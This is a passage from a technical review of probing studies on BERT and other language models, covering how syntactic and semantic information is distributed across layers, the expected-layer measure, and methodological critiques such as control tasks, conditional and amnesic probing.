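Added together, the gains equal the whole improvement from layer 0 to the top, so each gain divided by that total is the layer's share of the improvement. The expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by those shares:

expected layer = Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ, with ℓ from 1 to L

Suppose the probes for the invented model have F1 scores of 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.82 at layers 0 to 3. The gains are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 0.22. The expected layer is (1 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.02) / 0.22 = 1.4. This is close to 1 because layer 1 supplies about two-thirds of the improvement.

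Each probe also uses all the layers below it, so a layer that only passes information on adds nothing to the score. This is the main advantage over probing layers one at a time. However, the expected layer leaves out everything a probe can already extract from layer 0. In the table above, the embeddings alone score 91.8 on entity labelling and all layers together score 96.5, so the expected layer for that task describes only where the last 4.7 points come from.

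The expected layer can also be one that brings no improvement. If half the improvement came at layer 2 and half at layer 20, the expected layer would be 11.

### The order of the tasks

In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the average position of the tasks followed the order of the traditional language-processing pipeline: part-of-speech tags, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. This supports the layer ordering using tests on words and phrases, whereas Jawahar and colleagues tested whole sentences. The result also doesn't depend on whether tense and number count as semantic, because no task tests them on their own.

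The examples for all five steps, with constituent labelling standing for parsing, come from OntoNotes, a single collection of annotated text, so differences of genre cannot explain the order. Differences in distance might explain it, because the two mentions in a coreference example can be far apart, whereas a part-of-speech tag concerns one word. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) showed in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* that the ranking of the tasks shifts with the length of text each example spans.

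The tasks also differed in how localised they were. For syntactic tasks, both the weights and the gains were concentrated in a few layers. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were close to even and the score kept improving through nearly all the layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick left open whether BERT represents these things poorly or whether meaning is harder to localise. Either way, it is too strong to say that the upper layers hold meaning, because although coreference comes last, the most semantic tasks in the set draw on all the layers.

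### Why the two measures disagree

In BERT-large, most of the gains in cumulative scoring come in layers 1 to 7, while the layer weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Both results come from the same model and tasks, so claiming that BERT handles a task "at layer 5" or "at layer 13" means little without saying which measure was used.

The gains come early because most examples are easy. At layer 0, which has no context, the probe already gets 89% of part-of-speech tags right, and many of the remaining cases need only a neighbouring word or two. Tenney, Xia and colleagues had measured how much nearby words help on ELMo by giving a probe on its context-free vectors one extra token on either side of each word. That closed 72% of the gap to the full model, averaged over the tasks, and two tokens on either side closed 79%. A few layers of attention are enough to use clues that close. The hard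 examples, which need more of the sentence, may not be labelled correctly until much later layers, but there are too few of them to move the expected layer far.

A probe with access to every layer need not give the most weight to the layer where a piece of information first appeared, because later layers can retain it. The vector at layer 15, for example, can still contain what layer 4 contributed, along with later additions that help with hard cases. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that the largest weights tend to be on or just after the last layers that still improve the score, which is consistent with this explanation.

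Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, trained small probes on single layers of BERT-base and recorded which layer scored best on each task and which gained most over the layer below. The probe did best at layer 5 when it had to find the word that governs a given word in the parse tree, but the largest gain came at layer 1. It did best at layer 7 when it had to tag words whose part of speech is not the usual one for that word, as when "will" is a noun, and the largest gain again came at layer 1. Layers 1 to 3 together supplied 75% of all the gains on these unusual tags and 83% on the usual ones.

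This helps settle the disagreement that Rogers and colleagues noted, in which one study found basic syntax in BERT's early layers and another found it in the middle layers. The choice of measure can produce this difference by itself. Syntactic information arrives mostly in the first few layers but becomes easiest to read somewhat later, so a study that looks for gains will report early layers, while one that looks for the best score will report middle layers.

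### Sentences that depart from the order

The order of the tasks comes from averages over thousands of examples. To see what happens within individual sentences, Tenney, Das and Pavlick collected the predictions of every cumulative probe, from layer 0 upwards, on OntoNotes sentences with labels for five of the tasks. Since the probes predict most labels correctly from the start, they used a rule of thumb to pick out ambiguous sentences.

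One example sentence contains the words "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits". "Smoked" is sports slang for beating someone soundly, and "toronto" is a team. The entity-type probes first label "toronto" a place, a sensible guess for the word alone. According to Tenney and colleagues' poster, the role probes settle by layer 2 or 3 on "toronto" as the thing that was smoked, while the entity label changes from place to organisation only between layers 3 and 7. In this sentence the semantic role comes before the entity type, the reverse of the average order.

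The other example on the poster begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" is the name of a broadcaster. The probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. The tag changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity type changes from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. In layers 6 to 9, the probes begin to label "china today" as the agent of "blacked out". The pipeline order holds in this example, but only after the probes mislabel "today" in the early layers.

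Tenney, Das and Pavlick describe such cases as the model revising a low-level decision using higher-level information. They say that the pipeline order holds on average but that BERT often departs from it in individual sentences. The traces are suggestive, but they show changes in the output of separately trained probes. Nobody removed the information about the role of "toronto" to test whether the entity label would then stay wrong, and both changes might instead result from the same clues, "smoked" and "playoffs". The sentences were also chosen for their ambiguity, so they don't show how common revision is. The traces do show that the label a probe reads off a word can be wrong at layer 2 and right at layer 7 with no change in the input, and a misspelled word would need the same kind of correction.

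### How the parse tree takes shape

The edge probing tasks test syntax as a few broad skills. In *Derivational Probing*, Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) used the expected layer to study the order in which the parts of a single parse tree become readable. They distinguished links inside a phrase from links that join the phrases to the main verb. In "The film received positive reviews from critics", the link between "positive" and "reviews" is inside the object phrase. The links from "received" to "film" and "reviews" join the main verb to words that depend directly on it, which together might be called the frame of the sentence.

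If BERT's layers build the tree from the bottom up, the phrases should have lower expected layers than the frame. If they build the frame first and then fill in the phrases, the frame should have the lower expected layer. If they build both at the same time, the expected layers should be about equal.

The method combines cumulative scoring with the structural probe, which turns hidden vectors into distances that match the number of steps between words in the syntax tree.

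1. For each layer ℓ, the researchers mixed the vectors of layers 0 to ℓ with learned weights, as in edge probing.
2. They trained a structural probe on the mix and used its distances to build a tree for each test sentence.
3. From each tree they took only the links of the part in question, such as the object phrase, and counted how many matched the reference parse.
4. They computed the expected layer of that part from the gains in this score as ℓ increased.

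The researchers used 50,000 Wikipedia sentences, 40,000 of them for training, with reference trees from an automatic parser. Every sentence had a single clause and followed one of four common patterns, such as subject, verb and object in "The concert caused a major stir." They used the cased versions of BERT-base and BERT-large, which keep capital letters, and repeated the probe training five times with different random starting points.

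The frame had the highest expected layer in all four patterns and in both models. Subject, object and prepositional phrases tended to come lower, in bottom-up order. BERT-large's expected layers were only slightly higher than BERT-base's, although it has twice as many layers. The score for the whole tree levelled off around the middle layers and, unlike the scores of single-layer probes, did not fall towards the top. Someya and colleagues attribute this to the mixing of layers, since a probe that can still use layer 7 loses nothing when layer 12 is added.

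The result agrees with the pipeline study that small local facts come before larger structures. But part of the gap between phrases and frame may come from distance alone, and the design does not separate distance from structure size. Words within a phrase usually stand next to each other, while a subject or object can be several words away from its verb, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer of dependency labelling rises as the words move apart. Bottom-up construction also does not occur in every transformer. In an appendix, *Derivational Probing* reports that the expected layers of phrases and frame were close together in the left-to-right model GPT-2.

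Someya and colleagues then looked for a link between this timing and grammatical errors. They made 1,000 minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". To score a sentence, they masked its tokens one at a time and combined the probabilities that BERT gave to the original tokens. BERT-base gave the correct sentence the higher score in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983.

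In the pairs that BERT-base got wrong, the frame tended to form too early, before the links inside the subject phrase had settled. In "The authors beside the chef avoid spicy dishes", which it got right, "authors" and "avoid" came together around layer 5. In "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes", which it got wrong, the subject and verb were already close before layer 5. BERT-large showed the opposite pattern, with subject and verb coming together around layer 5 in one sentence it got right and only around layer 12 in one it got wrong. Someya and colleagues infer that there is a best range of layers for joining the subject to its verb, and that joining them earlier or later does harm.

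That inference rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other, and they point in opposite directions. A "best range" could explain almost any difference between right and wrong cases, so it needs to be tested by predicting the timing in advance, or by changing the timing and observing the errors. In both failures that the paper illustrates, the noun between subject and verb is "architects", which is plural like the subject, so it cannot have biased BERT towards a singular verb. The score covers every token in the sentence, so BERT may have gone wrong on a word other than the verb, in which case the position of the subject relative to the verb would not explain the error.

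## Objections to the layer ordering

The layer ordering comes from two 2019 studies whose conclusions were based mostly on reading tables and charts of scores. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, applied statistical tests to the same scores. They numbered the groups in Jawahar and colleagues' ten sentence tests (1 for surface, 2 for syntactic, 3 for semantic) and compared each test's group number with its best layer. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

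For all ten tests, τ was 0.596, a moderate agreement. Without the two surface tests, sentence length and word content, it fell to 0.269. Niu and colleagues also assigned each test a different layer, choosing the arrangement with the highest combined accuracy. τ was then 0.455 for all ten tests and 0.049 without the surface tests. The two surface tests therefore account for most of the ordering. The other eight do not establish that semantic information tends to come later, but they are too few to rule out a weak tendency.

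The word and phrase tests of Tenney, Das and Pavlick clearly support the pipeline order on only one of their two measures. Across their eight tasks, the expected layer correlated with the pipeline order at r = 0.933 (p = 0.0005), but the centre of gravity of the layer weights correlated at only r = 0.319 (p = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues still reject the expected layer. They argue that layer numbers are ranks and should not be averaged. This is their weaker argument, because a layer number also counts processing steps, even if step 20 need not change the representation as much as step 2. They also argue that the most semantic tasks have no specific location, since their scores rise gradually through nearly all the layers. A task that gained equally from all 24 layers of BERT-large would have an expected layer of 12.5, while a task that gained mostly from layer 1 would have a low one. The difference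 would reflect how widely the gains are spread, and that spread correlates with the pipeline order almost as strongly as the expected layer does (r = −0.869). The largest single gain comes at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks and by layer 4 for the other two. They conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, the semantic information more evenly spread.

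### GridLoc

The edge probes learn one set of layer weights per task and apply it to every sentence. GridLoc, a probe built by Niu and colleagues, computes new weights for each sentence, over the tokens as well as the layers.

1. At each layer, a small recurrent network reads the hidden vectors of all the tokens, and a softmax turns its output into one weight per token.
2. The probe adds up that layer's vectors, each multiplied by its weight, which leaves one vector per layer.
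3. A second softmax weights the layers, and the probe adds up the layer vectors in the same way.
4. A small classifier predicts the answer from the resulting vector.

In symbols, with H_ℓ for all the hidden vectors of layer ℓ and h_ℓ,t for the vector of token t:

a_ℓ = softmax(w · RNN(H_ℓ)), ĥ_ℓ = Σ_t a_ℓ,t h_ℓ,t

b = softmax(v · ĥ), z = Σ_ℓ b_ℓ ĥ_ℓ

The classifier's only input is z. The weights a show which tokens the probe used at each layer, and the weights b show which layers it used. Training updates the vectors w and v, the recurrent network and the classifier together.

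The researchers ran the ten sentence tests on uncased BERT-base with 20 random starting points and recorded the layer weights after each of 30 rounds of training, giving 600 readings per test. The weight was on low layers for the surface tests and spread from the middle to the top for the other eight, with no separation between the syntactic and semantic tests. Kendall's τ was 0.503 for all ten tests and 0.134 without the surface tests, close to the figures from the older scores.

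The layer with the most weight also varied between sentences and between random starting points. In the word-order test, its standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers under one starting point and 0.78 under another. Many sentences relied most on layer 12 under the first starting point but not under the second. Across the ten tests, the standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 for tense, and it was at least one layer in six of them. Changes with the random starting point make a result unreliable, whereas a wide spread between sentences does not by itself make an average over thousands of them unreliable. The syntactic and semantic peaks that Jawahar and colleagues reported are close together and are based on one score per layer.

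### Single tokens that carry the signal

GridLoc's token weights were much steadier than its layer weights. For nearly every sentence, the probe gave most weight to the same token at every layer, and that token made linguistic sense.

Researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a network relies on. For that reason, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, used a different method and reached similar answers. They trained a classifier on the average of the hidden vectors of all tokens except [CLS]. Then they estimated each token's contribution by multiplying its vector by the gradient of the right answer's probability.

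| Test | Tokens with most weight in GridLoc | Tokens that contributed most in Mohebbi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | [CLS] | The separator and the full stop, in higher layers |
| Word content | The word in question | Not tested |
| Top phrases | The first one or two words | Not tested |
| Word order | The two swapped words | The two swapped words |
| Tense | The verb or its ending | Endings such as "-ed" and "-s" |
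| Subject number | The subject noun or its ending | Left out because of faulty labels |
| Object number | The object noun or its ending | "a", "an" and the ending "-s" |
| Odd word | The replaced noun or verb | Not tested |
| Clause order | The conjunction | "and" and "but" |

Mohebbi and colleagues also compared hidden vectors without a probe. They swapped two neighbouring words and measured how far each token's vector moved. The swapped words moved more than the others, and the distance rose and fell across the layers much as the probe's accuracy did. When they reversed two clauses joined by "and" or "but", the conjunction's vector changed considerably and the other words' vectors hardly changed. Vectors for the ending "-s", which is one token whether it marks a plural noun ("books") or a present-tense verb ("reads"), split into two clusters after the first few layers.

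These results support the view that BERT represents such properties, since no classifier could have created them. They also make the layer profiles harder to interpret. A sentence-level profile may reflect changes in one or two tokens' vectors, plus the number of layers those changes take to reach the vector being tested. For example, the word-order score on the [CLS] vector may rise partly because the swapped words' own vectors change and partly because [CLS] gathers information from them.

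Tree depth is missing from the table because it was GridLoc's one exception. On that task the probe used different kinds of word at different layers, with prepositions getting most weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0, pronouns at 6.7 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues interpret this as information of a single level, word class, occupying several layers. But the probe was predicting tree depth, so its weights show where each kind of word helps with that task, not where BERT holds the word's class.

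### Probes that memorise

A probe with enough parameters can learn a task by itself, using the hidden vectors only to recognise words. Hewitt and Liang measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeping that tag wherever the word occurs. "Brand" might always be tagged as a preposition, for example. No rule of language predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

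A linear probe on the first layer above the embeddings of ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra capacity mainly helped it memorise random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units kept the real score at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. This matters for edge probing because its probes have a hidden layer of 256 units.

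Selectivity can also reverse a ranking of layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate at part-of-speech tagging on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the lower layer makes it easier to tell which word the probe is looking at, and that the word's identity is a strong clue to its tag. If so, part-of-speech accuracy would peak in low layers partly because they are close to the input. The difference between layers was less clear for links between words, where the simpler type of probe had nearly equal selectivity on both (6.7 and 6.2).

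Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, put the cost of memorising into the score itself. Imagine that one person has the hidden vectors and the correct tags, a second person has only the vectors, and the first must send the tags in as few bits as possible. A probe helps, because a tag to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits: 1 bit at a probability of one half, 3 bits at one eighth. But the second person needs the probe too, so its description adds to the bill:

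description length = cost of the probe − Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

Here x_i is a hidden vector and y_i its tag. A probe that has memorised a word list takes more bits to describe than one that has found a simple regularity. Voita and Titov estimated the total number of bits in two ways. The variational method counts the bits for the probe's weights directly. The online method sends the tags in growing portions, starting with 0.1% of the data, and retrains the probe on everything sent so far before coding the next portion, so a probe that needs many examples uses many bits on the early portions. The two methods gave broadly similar results.

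The table gives their results for ELMo with a large probe and the variational method. The selectivity column shows the difference between the two accuracies.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 103 | 612 |

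Sending the 950,028 real tags without any probe would take over 5,000 kilobits. At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, and only the description length shows that the random tags are harder to learn.

The two corrections favour different ELMo layers. Selectivity favours layer 2 and description length favours layer 1, probably because only selectivity penalises a layer for making words easy to recognise. Plain accuracy doesn't resolve the difference, because layer 1 scored higher than layer 2 with one random starting point and lower with another. The ranking by description length was the same with both. The variational code was shorter at layer 1 on all seven edge probing tasks, which ranged from tagging to coreference, so these results give no sign that ELMo holds semantic information in a higher layer than syntactic information. However, ELMo has only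 two layers above the embeddings, which makes it a poor model of BERT's 12 or 24, and neither paper applied its correction to BERT.

### Sentence length as a confound

Long sentences tend to have deeper trees, longer links between words and more subordinate clauses. A probe that could read only length would therefore predict many grammatical properties fairly well. *Probing Tasks Under Pressure* (Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues, 2021) tested for this in an Italian BERT. The probe was a linear regression on the [CLS] vector that predicted 77 properties of a sentence, such as the depth of its tree and the share of each word class. The study compared how well the probe predicted true and false values of these properties. The false values were either the true ones shuffled among sentences or random numbers within the true range. Stricter versions confined the changes to sentences of similar or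 identical length.

The probe predicted the true values far better than any of the false ones, which is evidence that it did not only pick up patterns in the data. But the false values were slightly easier to predict when they were consistent with sentence length, especially for tree structure and subordination. The researchers suspect that the probe partly relies on length for those properties.

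Miaschi and colleagues kept only sentences of 10 to 30 tokens, 21,991 in total, and the probe's scores barely differed between BERT's 12 layers. A line fitted through the scores had an average slope of −0.0017 per layer. An earlier study by the same group, with sentences of all lengths, had found significant differences between layers. They thought the narrow range of lengths might explain the discrepancy but left the question open. In a longer study, *Testing the Effectiveness of the Diagnostic Probing Paradigm on Italian Treebanks* (2023), they varied sentence length, again found better predictions for true values, and called length a highly influential factor that can confound a probe.

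If length caused much of the variation between layers, the layer profile of a grammatical property would partly reflect sentence length. This objection is weaker for the English studies, because length is easiest to predict from layer 3 of BERT-base and becomes harder to predict in later layers, while results on the syntactic tests keep improving until layers 6 to 9. Length alone therefore cannot produce their peak. Conneau and colleagues also chose the sentences for their tree-depth test so that depth and length were not correlated. Fitting a straight line can also miss differences between layers, because a profile that rises and then falls can have a slope of zero.

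### What the word alone gives away

A probe can tag most words correctly from BERT's embeddings, even without context. A higher layer may hold less information about the word itself and more about its surroundings, and a single score combines both changes.

Researchers often correct for this by subtracting the layer 0 score from the score of the layer under test. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, showed why that falls short. Write H(Y | B) for the lowest prediction error, measured as log loss, that a given family of classifiers can reach on the labels Y when it sees only the baseline B, here layer 0. Let φ be the vector from the layer under test. The usual correction estimates

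H(Y | B) − H(Y | φ)

and conditional probing estimates

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ).

The researcher trains two probes of the same size. One receives the layer 0 vector joined to a row of zeros, and the other receives the layer 0 vector joined to φ, the vector from the layer being tested. φ therefore gets no credit for information already in layer 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error is 0.30 with layer 0 alone, 0.28 with layer 9 alone and 0.10 with both. The usual correction compares the first two errors and credits layer 9 with 0.02, while conditional probing compares the first and third and credits it with 0.20. In their case study, Hewitt and colleagues found that part-of-speech information was accessible at deeper layers than previously thought. This moves the lowest step of the pipeline up, closer to the others.

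BERT computes its vectors from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the labels than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) used this fact to question whether probing makes sense. However, a layer can make information easier for a limited classifier to use. Conditional probing measures this, which is why the definition refers to a family of classifiers.

This objection applies most strongly to profiles that test one layer at a time. The cumulative scoring of Tenney, Das and Pavlick also gives the probe the lower layers, but it sums the layers, while conditional probing concatenates them.

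Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a paper from October 2026, adds an upper limit. The floor is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, the ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. A probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg used this to re-score published probes on large language models. One of these probes, a linear probe on a model of the game Othello, named the colour on each square with 74% accuracy. A classifier that knew only which player had placed each disc, and ignored later flips, got 80%, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks flips. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe got 99%, compared with a baseline of 81%.

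The tense test on BERT has a similarly high baseline. Labeling each sentence with the most common tense among its verbs would score 95.2%, above the 90.0% of BERT's best layer, so the test cannot show that any layer identifies the main verb.

Dividing by the headroom leaves the best layer and the expected layer unchanged, because a task's floor and ceiling are the same for every layer. It matters more when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On shifted data the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%. The score fell because the new data contained less information to recover, rather than because the model's representation was damaged. Conditional probing would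 have missed this, since the gain it measures also roughly halved. A drop in a probe's score on misspelled text could likewise come from a damaged representation or from less information in the text.

### Rival schemes for semantic roles

Linguists disagree about how to label who did what to whom, and every probe for these roles adopts one of the competing schemes. PropBank, a widely used scheme, numbers the participants of each verb, with 0 usually for the doer and 1 for the thing affected. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and uses about 30 named roles, so that in "John gave Mary a book" John is the agent, Mary the recipient and the book the theme. FrameNet describes situations, such as a purchase, and gives each its own roles, such as buyer and seller.

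*A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) probed multilingual BERT-base with all three schemes on the same sentences. The English data had 5 PropBank, 23 VerbNet and 189 FrameNet labels. The probe learned separate layer weights for the verb and for one participant. For the participant, it used much the same layers as a probe for grammatical links, whichever scheme supplied the labels. For the verb, the English PropBank probe again used the layers associated with grammar, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied on lower layers, which probes for word identity and dictionary form also weighted heavily. The VerbNet probe's verb weights were on somewhat higher layers than the FrameNet probe's.

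FrameNet, the scheme most concerned with meaning, drew on lower layers than PropBank, the one closest to grammar, so the result does not fit the layer ordering well. This is probably because FrameNet and VerbNet roles depend on the verb's sense or class, and much of that is lexical information.

In German, even the PropBank verb weights looked like those of the other two schemes. The German PropBank labels came from a collection that annotators had first labelled with FrameNet, and the numbering stayed consistent within each FrameNet situation. The English and German PropBank labels therefore led to different layers. The German data were small, with about 5,500 participants against 23,900 in English, and the German role probes scored between 59% and 73%, while the English ones scored above 90%.

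Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found the broad order in both languages, with word-level tasks relying on lower layers and a test of whether one sentence follows from another relying on higher ones. However, they inferred this from the layer weights, the measure that agreed less well with the pipeline order in tests by Niu and colleagues.

### Invented words

In ordinary text, a probe can pick "children" over "soup" as the subject of "eat" from meaning alone. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removes this clue by taking English sentences with known parse trees and replacing words with non-words, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". It uses 1,361 non-words, all pronounceable and with the right endings. "The children eat soup" might become "The florps drell snabe". The tree stays the same, so a probe that uses only syntax should do equally well on both.

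They trained two probes on normal sentences and tested them on both normal sentences and sentences with invented words, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which predicts tree distances from hidden vectors. The other, the perceptron probe, has the same form but is trained to predict the tree's links. Both did worse on the invented words with all three models. The perceptron probe's share of correct links fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, though on BERT it stayed 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that used context-free word vectors and positions.

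The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared it with a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for the sentence's length. BERT's lead over that baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa's shrank by 77%, and GPT-2 fell just below a baseline that links each word to its neighbour.

So some of what researchers have called syntax in BERT's middle layers is word meaning that happens to predict the syntax tree, though how much is uncertain. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that the fault may lie with their probes and not with BERT, because the probes had never seen invented words in training, and they make no claim about what BERT knows. They would have preferred to train on invented sentences as well but had too few non-words. The invented words also differ from real ones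 in the input, since BERT's tokenizer usually has to break an unknown string into fragments, as it does with a misspelled word. The test has no bearing on the order of the layers, because the researchers picked the best layer for each model and did not report results layer by layer. In Goldberg's agreement tests, BERT mostly chose the right verb form even among random content words, which suggests that its grasp of syntax does not depend entirely on word meaning.

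### Information that BERT may not use

Even a perfect probe would show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it and measuring how the model's word predictions changed.

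The removal works by repeated projection. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the property, say part of speech, from the hidden vectors. The classifier's weights pick out a direction w, and subtracting each vector's component along it,

h′ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w,

leaves that classifier with nothing to go on. A new classifier may still find the property along another direction, so the researcher repeats the step until a linear classifier can do no better than guess. The altered vectors then go on to the layer that predicts words. If the predictions suffer, BERT was using what the researcher removed. Because deleting any large part of a vector does harm, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

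Elazar and colleagues found that a high probing score for a property does not mean that BERT uses that property to predict words. They also re-examined the pipeline claim of Tenney, Das and Pavlick and reached a different interpretation of what the layers are useful for. The layer where a property gets its highest probing score is therefore weak evidence of where BERT processes that property.

Amnesic probing removes only what a linear classifier can find, so a property may survive in a form that later layers can still use. It can also remove too much, since any information that shares a direction with the removed property, such as part of speech, disappears with it. These problems make the size of an effect hard to interpret, but a high probing score still doesn't show that the model uses the property.

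### What survives

The finding that surface information fades in the higher layers holds up best. Jawahar and colleagues found this using the [CLS] vector, Niu and colleagues using weights over all tokens, and Mohebbi and colleagues using averaged vectors, where the accuracy of exact sentence-length estimates fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last. The separator and full stop tokens still hold some surface information at the last layer.

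No reanalysis has found a boundary between syntactic and semantic layers in the whole-sentence tests. The order of the edge probing tasks holds up better, but it needs a more modest description. Probing accuracy stops improving at earlier layers for labels that depend on a word and its near neighbours than for labels that depend on more of the sentence. Part-of-speech tags are mostly of the first kind and coreference labels of the second, which is enough to produce the pipeline order on average. This difference also explains why the order shifts with the distance between words, as Slobodkin and colleagues found, and why a FrameNet probe can use the lower layers to identify a verb's meaning.

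## Later models and other languages

The layer ordering comes from studies of BERT-base and BERT-large, which one research group trained on the same English text, so it might be specific to that training or to English. Since 2020, researchers have run similar probes on BERT models for other languages, larger models of a different design, and BERT after further training for a particular task. In nearly all of them, information about which word a token stands for fades with depth, but the layers where grammar and meaning are easiest to detect vary a good deal.

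### Dutch and multilingual BERT

The closest repeat of the pipeline study is in Dutch. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) compared BERTje, which was trained only on Dutch text, with multilingual BERT (mBERT), which Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Both models have 12 layers. They used edge probes for part-of-speech tagging, dependency labelling, entity labelling and coreference. For tagging and dependency labelling, they used both a Wikipedia dataset and a news dataset, and the layer weights hardly differed between the two datasets.

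BERTje's tasks came out in roughly the same order as in English, though de Vries and colleagues describe that order as placing entities before parsing, while Tenney and colleagues placed parsing first.

The probes' layer weights peaked somewhere in layers 5 to 9 and fell towards the last layers. De Vries and colleagues suggest that they fell because BERT's training makes the last layers turn the vectors back into particular tokens, which loses some general information.

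For every task, mBERT's weights peaked at an earlier layer than BERTje's. The suggested reason, which the researchers did not test, is that mBERT has to choose its output from a large vocabulary shared by many languages, so it may need to start turning vectors back into tokens sooner. At layer 0, however, the probes relied more on BERTje than on mBERT, except in coreference, where the difference was small. A subword token that occurs in several languages gives less information about a Dutch word than a token from a purely Dutch vocabulary.

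The single peak in part-of-speech tagging combines different patterns for different kinds of words. De Vries and colleagues trained 26 single-layer probes, one for each of the 13 sets of vectors in each model. For 85% of the test words, all 26 probes were right, so the researchers studied the other 1,720. Scores for function words, such as pronouns and determiners, rose over the first six layers and then stayed level. Scores for verbs kept improving for longer than those for nouns. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives much more often in the upper half of the network than in the lower half.

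The BERTje probes labelled some words correctly at lower layers, wrongly at later ones, and then correctly again. For example, they called the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-language") a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, but labelled it correctly below layer 4 and above layer 9. De Vries and colleagues recommend combining several layers instead of picking the best one.

### Seven languages compared

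Kunz and Kuhlmann ran their probes on seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on one language. One pair of tasks was tagging words with usual and unusual parts of speech, and the other was finding a word's parent in the parse tree (the word that governs it) and its grandparent. The table gives the layer with the highest accuracy.

| Language | Usual tags | Unusual tags | Parent | Grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
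| Czech | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| English | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Finnish | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| German | 6 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Hebrew | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Swedish | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Turkish | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

Unusual tags peak later than usual ones in all seven languages. The order of the other pair is much less consistent, with the grandparent peaking later in three languages, at the same layer in three, and earlier in Swedish. The peak layer for a given task also varies widely between languages. Unusual tags peak at layer 11 in German and layer 4 in Finnish, in networks of the same depth.

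Kunz and Kuhlmann found that the layer with the largest gain over the one below was among the first four for every task and language. By that measure, the unusual tags came earlier on average than the usual ones (layer 1.3 against 2.3), the reverse of the order in the table. They concluded that the orderings are not robust and that this raises questions about the validity of probing in general.

The differences may not come from the languages, because different groups trained these models on different texts with different vocabularies, and the probes were trained on only 1,000 sentences per language. Two German models might differ as much as the German and English models do.

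### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

BERT is an encoder, in which each token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. Most of today's large language models are decoders, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models of both kinds, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1.

They used linear probes to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. Each probe's input was the word's hidden vector, or that of its last subword token if the tokenizer had split the word. The table shows the probes' accuracy in English, in percent, at the bottom, middle and top of seven of the models.

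| Model (layers) | Type | Word identity: bottom | Middle | Top | Inflection: bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (12) | Encoder | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 |
| BERT-large (24) | Encoder | 89.6 | 73.7 | 53.1 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 94.9 |
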